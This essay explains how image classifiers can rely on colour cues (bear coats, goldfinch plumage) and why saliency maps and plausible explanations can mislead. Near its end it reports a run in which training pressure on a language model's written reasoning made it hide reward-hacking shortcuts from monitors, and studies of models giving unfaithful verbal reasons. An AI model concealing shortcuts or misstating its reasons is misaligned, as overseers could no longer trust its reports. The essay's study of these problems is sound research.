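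Brown bears don't carry that variant, but 60% of those examined had a different change in the same gene. Puckett and colleagues tested both changes in mouse cells that had no working TYRP1. The black bear variant restored pigment about half as well as the normal human protein, and the brown bear variant only 14% as well. The brown bear variant may not be the original cause of the species' colour, since many brown bears lack it.

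Chemical analysis showed that the lighter coats of both species contain less dark pigment than black coats, but no more reddish pigment. It found no significant difference between brown bears and brown-coated black bears, but the sample included only three brown bears, so the analysis could have missed a modest difference. The reflectance measurements are better evidence of the overlap. They suggest that a network couldn't tell the species apart just by measuring a coat's average shade more precisely.

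The pattern of colour might help more. Many, but not all, grizzlies have white-tipped hair on the back and shoulders, so from a distance their legs look darker than their upper parts. According to the National Park Service's *Bear Ecology*, many grizzlies around Yellowstone also have a light-brown band around the body.

Puckett and colleagues estimate that the black bear's variant arose about 9,360 years ago in the southwest and then spread north and east. They expect brown coats to become more common in the east, so a colour rule that works there now may slowly become less reliable. Their simulations suggest that the variant gave bears a slight advantage. One hypothesis is that black bears benefit from looking like brown bears. They found no link between the variant's frequency and the former range of brown bears, but their method couldn't rule out this explanation.

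### Where colour works and where people need it

How well colour separates the species depends on the region. Rounds gathered records of more than 40,000 black bears for *Distribution and analysis of colour morphs of the black bear (Ursus americanus)* (1987). The share with black coats fell from north to south in the Rocky Mountains and from the Pacific coast inland. The regional figures below come from the Park Service, the North American Bear Center's *Black Bear Color Phases*, and *Unraveling the mystery of the glacier bear* (Lewis, Roffler and colleagues, 2020).

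| Place | Black bears with black coats |
|---|---|
| Southeast Alaska (bears killed by hunters, 1990–2018) | 96.6% |
| Minnesota | About 95% |
| Forested states bordering the Great Plains | 75–95% |
| Yellowstone | About 50% |
| Western states with meadows and open forest | Under half |

Colour would nearly always give the right answer in Minnesota, but nobody there needs it to tell black bears from brown bears, because the state has no resident brown bears. Yellowstone is one of the few areas south of Canada where both species live, and about half the black bears there aren't black.

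Southeast Alaska is an exception, because both species live there and nearly all the black bears are black, so a brown coat should usually mean a brown bear. The National Park Service's *Bear Identification* page for Glacier Bay nevertheless says that "Simply looking at color doesn't help." This seems too strong as a statement about probabilities, but brown bears there can be black, and the regional figure may not hold within the park. Lewis and colleagues report that a cinnamon black bear was first recorded on the bay's shoreline in 1967, and that such bears are now common on its lower eastern side. The hunting figures may also be unrepresentative, because some hunters seek out bears of a rare grey colour.

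People learn what black bears look like from the bears around them, much as a network learns from its photographs. In The Nature Conservancy's *When Is a Black Bear Actually a Blue Bear?* (2017), the writer recalls hearing stories of cinnamon bears while growing up in Pennsylvania but never seeing one, then seeing several after moving to Idaho. Someone who had stayed in Pennsylvania would have had little reason to doubt that all black bears are black.

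### What a colour rule would score

An invented example shows how a colour rule can score well on photographs and fail outdoors. The rule is to call every black-coated bear a black bear and every brown-coated bear a brown bear. Let $b$ be the share of black bears with black coats, $g$ the share of brown bears with brown coats, and $\pi$ the share of all the bears that are black bears. The rule's accuracy is

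$$A = \pi b + (1-\pi)g$$

and the chance that a brown-coated bear really is a brown bear is

$$P = \frac{(1-\pi)g}{(1-\pi)g + \pi(1-b)}$$

Suppose a set of photographs has equal numbers of black bears and brown bears, and that 95% of the black bears are black and 90% of the brown bears are brown. A rule that identifies the species by coat colour would score 92.5%. Now suppose that in the field black bears outnumber brown bears nine to one, and half of the black bears have brown coats. Of 1,000 bears, the rule would get 450 black bears and 90 brown bears right, an accuracy of 54%, whereas always answering "black bear" would score 90%.

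The table separates the two changes. The share of brown bears with brown coats stays at 90% throughout.

| Black bears with black coats | Numbers of each species | Accuracy | Brown-coated bears that are brown bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Equal | 92.5% | 95% |
| 95% | Nine black to one brown | 94.5% | 67% |
| 50% | Equal | 70% | 64% |
| 50% | Nine black to one brown | 54% | 17% |

Changing only the species ratio slightly raises accuracy, so the change in coats causes the drop. But together the two changes reduce the chance that a brown-coated bear is a brown bear to one in six.

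Accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes matter. Of the rule's 460 errors, 450 are black bears that it classifies as brown bears, and a hunter who made that mistake would only miss a legal shot. The other 10 are black-coated brown bears, which a hunter following the rule might kill illegally. They make up about 2% of the black-coated bears.

If a person and a network both follow this rule, they agree on all 1,000 bears, and Cohen's kappa is 1, its highest possible value. They are also wrong about the same 460 bears. When both say "brown bear", the chance that they are right is one in six, the same as when either says it alone, because both answers follow the same rule.

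Checking a different feature adds information. Suppose a second person looks only for a hump, and reports one on 90% of brown bears and, mistakenly, on 10% of black bears, whatever the coat colour. Among the 540 brown-coated bears, this person reports a hump on 81 brown bears and 45 black bears, so 64% of the brown-coated bears with a reported hump are brown bears.

### How lay judgement enters the labels

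A network can also learn the mistaken cue from people through its labels. Luccioni and Rolnick found that 12.3% of ImageNet's wild-animal validation labels were wrong, with error rates ranging from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles. They suggest that inexperience could have affected the labels at two stages, when photographers described their images and when the public voted.

Some errors came from taking a name too literally. The kit fox is a species, but "kit" also means a young fox, and 92% of the photographs in that class showed young foxes of other species. In the class for leaf beetles, a family of insects, 52% of the photographs were wrong, mostly showing other beetles sitting on leaves. "Brown bear" can lead to the same mistake, because in everyday English it also describes a black bear with a brown coat.

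It is unclear whether this happened to the bears. Luccioni and Rolnick's paper gives no error rate for either bear class. Neither is among the ten classes with the highest error rates, but the tenth has a rate of 60%, so the rates for bears could still be high. The method also favoured existing labels, because when the two specialists who checked the group of mammals that includes bears disagreed about whether a label was correct, it counted as correct.

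Even a count of wrong bear labels wouldn't show whether colour caused the errors. The specialists recorded whether each label was right but not the animal's coat colour, and the researchers asked for the true species only for birds. Someone would have to go back to the bear photographs and record each animal's coat colour and true species.

Another invented example shows how such errors could affect a benchmark. The benchmark has 1,000 photographs of black bears and 1,000 of brown bears. Of these, 200 of the black bears have brown coats and 100 of the brown bears have black coats. Voters label 150 of the brown-coated black bears as brown bears and label every other photograph correctly.

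| Classifier | Correct species | Agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Colour rule | 85% | 92.5% |
| Perfect identification | 100% | 92.5% |

The perfect classifier is marked wrong on all 150 mislabelled bears. The colour rule is marked right on those bears and wrong only on the 50 brown-coated black bears with correct labels and the 100 black-coated brown bears, so the two classifiers get the same benchmark score. A person who also sorted bears by colour would not notice that the 150 labels were wrong.

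### The goldfinch that is mostly another goldfinch

In ImageNet's goldfinch class, many photographs are mislabelled, and measurements show that the classifier relies on colour. The label includes *Carduelis carduelis*, the scientific name of a species found in Europe, Asia and Africa. Luccioni and Rolnick's specialists judged that 90% of the class's validation photographs were mislabelled, and most of these showed the American goldfinch, *Spinus tristis*.

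In the colour-swapping experiment by Wagner and colleagues, VGG16 classified 48 photographs labelled "goldfinch" as goldfinches, but almost none of them after the swaps. Each class has only 50 validation photographs, and at the specialists' error rate just 5 of those show the correct species. At least 43 of the 48 must therefore have shown another species.

The European goldfinch is mostly brown, with a red face and a yellow bar on each wing, while the male American goldfinch in summer is bright yellow, with a black cap and wings. VGG16 probably learned to recognise the American bird, largely by its yellow, and to assign it to the class that contains the European one. The swaps changed every colour at once, so they don't prove that yellow was the colour that mattered. Recolouring only the yellow feathers would test this.

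If a heat map or a synthetic image showed that the network relies on yellow, an American viewer would probably find this sensible, while a British viewer might wonder why it doesn't rely on the red face.

The goldfinch problem is easier to fix than the bear problem. Renaming the class "American goldfinch" would correct most of its labels, and the network could keep using the same colour. Renaming the bear classes "black-coated bear" and "brown-coated bear" would also make a colour rule correct, but the labels would no longer identify the species.

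### When colour is a sound cue

If colour predicts the labels, then arguably the network did what it was trained to do, and colour is a sound cue for the task as labelled. That would be good enough for software that helps someone find holiday photographs of bears that look brown.

For many categories, colour is also a valid cue outside the dataset. The classes that lost nearly all their correct answers in Wagner and colleagues' experiment include the redbone, the Irish terrier, the vizsla (a rust-coloured hunting dog) and the orange. Breeders select dogs partly for coat colour, so a network that uses it to name a breed is using a real difference. Hagen and colleagues' experiments showed that expert birdwatchers use colour too.

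Even an expert description of the black bear, Larivière's *Ursus americanus* (2001), includes fur colour in its diagnosis, saying that the species is usually black and darker than a brown bear. Larivière distinguishes brown-coated black bears from brown bears by their lack of a prominent hump, front claws about as long as the hind claws, and smaller body. Colour can therefore be a reasonable first clue if the observer then checks the animal's build.

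The amount of weight it deserves depends on the population. In the invented photographs, a brown coat is 18 times as common among brown bears as among black bears (90% against 5%). In the invented field population it is only 1.8 times as common (90% against 50%). If coat colour is independent of the other features within each species, a brown coat should shift the difference between the two logits by

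$$\ln 18 \approx 2.9 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \ln 1.8 \approx 0.6$$

towards brown bear. A network trained on the photographs would learn a value near 2.9. Outdoors, the evidence from a black bear's face and shoulders would then have to overcome almost five times as large a push towards the wrong answer as the coat justifies. The network could make this mistake even if it used the bear's build as well as its colour.

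### When colour changes or disappears

Colour can also be an unreliable cue when an individual animal changes colour. Larivière notes that a black bear's colour may change from one moult to the next, so a colour rule could assign the same bear to different species in different years. Male American goldfinches lose most of their bright yellow in winter, so a network that learned to recognise them from summer photographs could fail to recognise them then.

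Some photographs have no colour. Biologists often survey wildlife with camera traps, which take a picture when an animal passes. *The Potential of Diffusion-Based Near-Infrared Image Colorization* explains that a visible flash at night can frighten animals away and distort population estimates, so many traps use infrared light, which animals can't see, and produce pictures in shades of grey. In the desert survey described in *Comparing fine-grained and coarse-grained object detection for ecology* (2024), all the night pictures are black and white. The similar species in that survey include the red kangaroo and the western grey kangaroo, which, like the bears, are named after colours that the night pictures don't show.

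These pictures differ from greyscale copies of daytime photographs because their brightness depends on how well fur reflects infrared light, which may not match how dark the fur looks to the eye. A network that had learned to sort bears by darkness could therefore fail on these pictures in ways that an ordinary greyscale test wouldn't predict.

Networks trained on night pictures can still do very well on them. *Animal Detection and Classification from Camera Trap Images* compares models trained separately on daytime and night-time pictures. YOLOv5m's accuracy ranged across species from 94.2% to 99.5% by day and from 97.7% to 99.5% at night. Cascade R-CNN's accuracy at night was above 95% for most species, but only 92.8% for roe deer and 88.2% for dogs. Many of the species, such as tigers, badgers and musk deer, are easy to tell apart by shape or markings. The results show that colour isn't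 essential for recognising these animals, but they don't show how well a network trained on colour photographs would recognise them without colour.

Training one network on both day and night pictures can give lower accuracy than training a separate network for each. In *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection* (2020), researchers trained networks to decide whether a picture contained an animal. The day network was right 94% of the time and the night network 98%, or 96% overall, while a single network trained on both kinds of picture was right 91% of the time. The researchers attribute the high night score partly to plainer, more uniform backgrounds.

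Other differences between day and night also make these comparisons hard to interpret. *ShadowWolf* (2025), which describes a system for analysing pictures of wolves, reports that detection scores were, unexpectedly, generally better at night. It attributes this to the camera's infrared lamp, which reaches no further than 15 metres, so night pictures show only nearby animals. A fair test of colour would need animals at similar distances by day and night, and pairs of species that resemble each other as closely as the bears do.

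People can respond to missing colour by declining to answer. *Morphological, Phaneroptic, Habitat and Population Description of Three Muntjac Species*, a study of small deer in a Tibetan nature reserve, required daytime pictures for identifying species, because poor night pictures could lead to mistakes. It also used different cameras to check the animals' body colour. InceptionV1 can't decline, because softmax always divides a total score of one among the categories on its list. *Is conservation AI ready?* describes a related risk, that a classifier may assign an animal missing from its list to the most similar category unless the system includes an "unknown" option. For bears photographed at night, a "bear, species uncertain" option would serve the same purpose.

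## When only the explanation matches

The explanation of a network's decision can also look just like one a person would give, even when the network and the person use quite different cues. Some explanation methods produce pictures that depend almost entirely on the photograph and very little on the network.

### Maps that trace edges

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, looked for this problem by replacing a network's learned numbers with random ones. They made heat maps from the trained InceptionV3, then randomised it in 17 steps, from the output back to the first layer, and made the maps again after each step. A map that explains the trained network should change greatly over these steps.

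Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when random numbers replaced the network's weights. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which passes a gradient back through the network but discards its negative parts, stayed the same. They still showed a junco, a small songbird, even though a network with random weights can't recognise one. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM, failed in the same way.

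Two other methods multiply gradients by pixel values, so the photograph itself shows through in the map. The junco was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, lost all relation to the original almost at once. A viewer who sees only the size of each value would miss this change.

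In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so a network could only memorise them. On handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer.

Part of the cause is convolution itself. Adebayo and colleagues worked through a tiny network that applies one 3-by-3 kernel $w$, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest to give an output $l$. If $a$ is 1 where the kernel's response is zero or positive and 0 elsewhere, the gradient at a pixel is

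$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

In an evenly coloured area, $a$ is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, $a$ varies, and so does the gradient. Edges therefore appear in the map even if the kernel is random.

On a photograph of a bear, an explanation method that traces edges would outline the ears, muzzle and shoulders and leave an evenly black coat blank. Wildlife agencies recommend using the outlined features to tell bears apart, so the map could make a network seem to use them even if it sorts bears purely by colour.

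Researchers still use the randomisation check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier, finds that randomising the network greatly changes the maps, and takes this as a sign that the maps show what the model uses. But passing the check shows only that the maps depend on the network. Grad-CAM also passes, and its maps can't separate a coat's colour from its texture.

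### Stopping at the expected pattern

Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which uses no network, can also highlight parts of a photograph that seem relevant to the right answer. Anyone who mistakes those edges for an explanation risks confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits existing beliefs. For example, a viewer who expects a bear's face to be highlighted has little reason to look further once it is.

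Authors can cause the same error by choosing which map to print. Suppose a method marks the bear's face in one photograph out of five, for reasons unrelated to the network's decision. An author who looks through the maps for ten photographs has about an 89% chance ($1 - 0.8^{10}$) of finding at least one with the face marked. Readers can judge the printed map only if the author reports how many others looked like it, preferably in a random sample of photographs.

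*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, by Jin and colleagues, cites a study in which 8 of 25 machine-learning practitioners chose an explanation method because its explanations looked plausible.

Plausible maps may also influence experts' decisions. Jin and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours on 25 scans. The surgeons gave their own judgement, saw a program's answer with a heat map, and then made a final decision. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the map matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 decisions that agreed with the program and 3.82 for the 95 that didn't. Jin and colleagues estimate that plausible maps made agreement more likely, after allowing for how easy each scan was. But the experiment can't rule out that surgeons who already agree with a diagnosis also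 rate its map more generously.

### Cues nobody looks for

A viewer may correctly conclude that a network uses the expected cue but miss another cue that matters more. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built networks with a known fault to test whether explanations would reveal it. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, using two sets of X-rays and a set of dog photographs. To confirm that a network relied on the added cue, they applied it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured the share it then assigned to the cue's class. They required this share to be above 85% for a faulty network and below 10% for a normal one.

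They then compared heat maps using a score for visual similarity, on which 1 means identical. These are the results for dog photographs with the tag:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged photographs, with an ideal map of the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Normal network on tagged photographs, with the same ideal map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
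| Faulty and normal networks on untagged photographs | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

The first two rows are nearly the same, so a map that highlights the tag is little evidence that the network uses it. Guided Backpropagation was best at finding the tag, but a method that traces edges would find a printed tag in any photograph.

The last row represents someone who doesn't know about the tag and has only ordinary photographs. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that this person could not tell from the maps that anything was wrong. But by their own rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.4 is weak, so the two networks' maps did differ for three of the methods. Someone with only one network would have no other maps to compare with.

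TCAV, the concept-vector method, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically. It raised no false alarms, but it missed the blur. When they tested only the medical concepts that a doctor would expect to matter, the faulty and normal networks had similar scores.

Two hundred people then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a model themselves. Without an explanation, the median rating for the faulty network was 4. Among people who hadn't heard about possible spurious cues, each of three kinds of explanation lowered the median to 3, which suggests some doubt but not rejection. The median fell to 2 only among people who saw TCAV scores and knew there might be a spurious cue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing explanation methods of all types and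 argues, more hopefully, that some may detect cues the user doesn't know about.

An unexpected cue might be a salmon river in the background of many brown bear photos. Someone who looked for fur colour would find it and might never think to check for rivers. A slight tint from one photographer's camera would be even harder to notice because it covers the whole picture. A simple precaution is to blank out the animals and test the network on what remains. If it still separates the two classes, it has learned something from the surroundings. This test doesn't require anyone to guess the cue beforehand.

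### Changing the explanation but not the answers

People sometimes deliberately alter an explanation without changing the model's predictions. Geirhos and colleagues did this to feature visualisations by adding a circuit to InceptionV1, and Adebayo and colleagues (2018) cite two groups that manipulated heat maps.

A technical choice can change an importance map without changing the classifier's answers. One method calculates a pixel's importance by multiplying its value by its gradient. Suppose a network's black-bear score falls by 0.02 for each step up in a pixel's brightness, so the gradient is −0.02. If the program stores pure black as 0, a black pixel's importance is −0.02 × 0 = 0. If the program first subtracts 128 from every pixel, black becomes −128 and its importance becomes −0.02 × −128 = 2.56. Adjusting a constant in the network's first layer cancels the subtraction, so both versions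 give the same answer for every photograph, but only the second version's map shows black fur as important.

Researchers call it "fairwashing" when an explanation hides a model's unfairness. According to Jin and colleagues, Aïvodji and colleagues showed that searching for explanations that look fair can conceal the unfair features a model uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani then used such explanations to increase 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions. This is possible because several explanations can fit a model's answers about equally well. For example, if every black bear in a test set is black and every brown bear is brown, the explanation "it looks for a shoulder hump" correctly predicts every answer of a network that uses only colour.

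### The case against plausibility

Jin and colleagues conclude that researchers should not evaluate or tune explanation methods by their plausibility. They examine six reasons for doing so.

Jin and colleagues accept that plausibility helps people understand an explanation, but they show that it isn't necessary. In their example, a program identifies a bee and its heat map highlights the flowers. The map alone is confusing. Once a caption names the flowers, a viewer can see that the program used the wrong cue, even though the explanation is no more plausible.

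A second argument is that plausible explanations make a model more transparent. Jin and colleagues object that plausibility measures how well an explanation matches human reasons, while faithfulness measures how well it matches the model, so the two scores are independent. This assumes that the model and the human reasons are unrelated, which isn't always true. A network trained on labels from people who sort bears by colour will probably use colour too. But in that case we expect it to use colour because we know how the bears were labelled, and a plausible explanation adds nothing unless it is also faithful.

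The argument about trust is the most detailed. Plausible explanations make people more willing to accept an answer whether or not it is right, and Jin and colleagues expect people to lose trust in the whole system once they discover convincing explanations for wrong answers. They also prove a limit on what such explanations can achieve. In their simplified setting, a person either accepts the program's answer or ignores it and decides alone. Let $A_m$ be the program's accuracy, $A_p$ the person's, and $r$ and $w$ the shares of the program's right and wrong answers that the person accepts. If the person's errors are independent of the program's, their joint accuracy is

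$$A_{\text{team}} = A_m r + A_p\left[A_m(1-r) + (1-A_m)(1-w)\right]$$

If plausibility is unrelated to correctness, then $r = w$ and the formula reduces to $rA_m + (1-r)A_p$. This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the better of the two accuracies. If the program is right 80% of the time, the person is right 70% of the time and the acceptance rate is 70%, joint accuracy is 77%. If the person accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, it rises to 87%. Explanations therefore improve joint accuracy only if they look less convincing when the program is wrong.

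The fourth reason is that people judge one another's explanations by whether they make sense. Jin and colleagues, like Jacovi and Goldberg, reply that an explanation should be judged by whether it matches what the model did. They compare an explanation method to a telescope, which should show what is there.

A plausibility score depends on both the model and the explanation method, so switching to a method with more plausible maps raises the score without changing the model. This matters because some researchers also take plausible explanations as a sign that a model has learned good features. Jin and colleagues compared 16 methods on brain-tumour classifiers and found that those with more plausible maps on average also produced more misleading ones, meaning plausible maps for poor predictions. Part of this follows automatically, since a method that makes all its maps more plausible also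 does so for wrong predictions, but it is still a real drawback of choosing a method by how plausible its maps look.

In earlier work on two medical tasks, Jin and colleagues found no significant difference in plausibility between maps for right and wrong predictions. This is evidence against the last reason, that a plausible explanation suggests a correct prediction.

One reply is that people can't use an explanation they don't understand, however faithful it is. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that the right balance between the two depends on how the explanation is used. A doctor who relies on an unfaithful explanation may harm a patient, whereas someone using a program to learn a subject may benefit more from an explanation that makes sense.

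Human reasons are also sometimes the right standard for judging a classifier. We fault the newsgroup classifier for relying on "Posting" because a sensible person wouldn't. For bears, a hump and long, pale claws are good reasons to say "brown bear", so it would be reasonable to prefer a network that used them.

Jin and colleagues accept that training a model towards human reasons may improve it. They also suggest using plausibility as a step in testing whether explanations help people, for example to spot errors. So human reasons can be a standard for judging the model once a faithful explanation has shown what it does, but agreement with those reasons can't show that the explanation is faithful.

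Faithfulness is also hard to measure. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the randomisation tests, yet both were among the five methods that scored highest for faithfulness on the brain-tumour task.

### Training on explanations

If we want a network to use particular cues, we can try to train it to give the right explanations. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this by penalising gradients in the wrong places. Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, their training loss is

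$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\sum_n\sum_d\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2$$

Here $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the network assigns to class $k$ for image $n$. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person marked input $d$ in that image as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The penalty therefore grows when small changes to the marked inputs would affect the output.

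They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images the shade of the square depended on the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but 55% of the test images. With the penalty on the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level as a network trained on digits without squares. This is good evidence because it comes from changing the cue, not from looking at the explanations.

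A second experiment used tiny coloured images that a network could sort by either of two rules: whether the four corners had the same colour, or whether three pixels at the top all had different colours. Ordinary training always produced the corner rule. Penalising the network for using the corners made it switch to the other rule. About 1,000 marked images, 5% of the total, were enough for this, or 50 if every training batch included some.

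In both experiments, the unwanted cue was in a separate part of the image. A bear's coat colour can't be isolated this way, because the same pixels also show the shape of its face and shoulders. Marking the whole bear as irrelevant would discourage the network from using its shape as well as its colour.

A network can also satisfy the penalty and keep the cue. Ross and colleagues note that gradients describe only small changes and can be zero far from the boundary between classes. Suppose $c$ is +1 for a black coat and −1 for a brown one, and compare two networks whose margins in favour of black bear are

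$$m_1 = 2c \qquad\qquad m_2 = 2\tanh(5c)$$

Both networks give a margin of about +2 for a black coat and −2 for a brown one. At a black coat, the slope of $m_1$ is 2, while the slope of $m_2$ is only about 0.002. A penalty on the squared slope therefore falls from 4 for $m_1$ to about 0.000003 for $m_2$, although recolouring the bear still changes the margin of $m_2$ by about 4. The second network depends on colour as much as the first, but its gradient map would hardly show it.

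Ross and colleagues saw an unwanted cue return in another version of their method. They trained a series of networks on the digits and penalised each for using the pixels that had mattered most to the earlier ones. The first penalty restored normal accuracy, but by the end of the series the grey squares were highlighted again in some explanations.

A recent case from language models shows what can happen when training acts on a written explanation. These models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs that a model has taken a shortcut, such as exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a run in which the training process had access to the model's written reasoning and so put pressure on its content. Words associated with shortcuts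 became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The run was small and not part of any production model, and the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure caused the drop. An image classifier trained to produce human-like heat maps could likewise keep using a cue that its maps no longer show, so it needs testing on altered photographs.

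### Reasons given in words

Some models can name the animal in a photograph and then explain the choice in a sentence. Agarwal and colleagues say such explanations are persuasive because the models are trained on large amounts of human writing and then on people's feedback, neither of which ensures that the explanations are faithful. An animal's name alone may suggest a reason. A model that has answered "common yellowthroat" can add "because of its yellow throat" even if the throat had no effect on the answer.

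Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a test for this kind of mismatch, using questions in text. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as a job candidate's age or gender, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The researchers collect 50 answers to each version. They measure a concept's effect by how much the answers change, averaging over the $n$ rewritten questions $x'$:

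$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x'} D_{\text{KL}}\left(P(y \mid x')\,\Vert\,P(y \mid x)\right)$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of answer probabilities are the same and increases the more they differ. The researchers also count how often the model's explanations give the concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures across concepts, so it is high when the explanations mostly cite the concepts that affect the model's answers.

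In one example, GPT-3.5 compared a man and a woman for a nursing job and chose the woman 74% of the time. After the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills and age but never gender.

Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical exams. Newer models have since replaced all three.

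| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The estimates are imprecise. GPT-4o's score on the bias questions, for instance, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.86. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer the most, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned the patient's vital signs, which had less than a quarter as much effect.

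Two image experiments described earlier each cover half of a similar test for animals. Bader and colleagues' pictures of altered birds test whether a model reports the features that are there, and Yu and colleagues' recoloured dogs test whether colour affects a model's answers. To find out whether a field mark the model cites affected its answer, an experimenter would need to record the model's reasons and each mark's effect on the answer for the same photographs.

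Suppose we ask a model to identify 100 male common yellowthroats, which have a black mask as well as a yellow throat, and to give its reasons. We then recolour the throat in one set of copies, recolour the mask in another and replace the background in a third. The results here are invented:

| Feature | Given as a reason | Answers that change when we alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow throat | 90% | 12% |
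| Black mask | 40% | 70% |
| Background | 0% | 5% |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.03, so the stated reasons would barely predict what affected the answers. A birdwatcher might still find those reasons convincing, because a yellow throat is a real field mark of the species.

We should also get a new explanation from the model after each change. If the explanation still mentions a yellow throat when the throat in the picture is grey, the phrase probably came from the bird's name or from what the model had learned about the species, not from the photograph.
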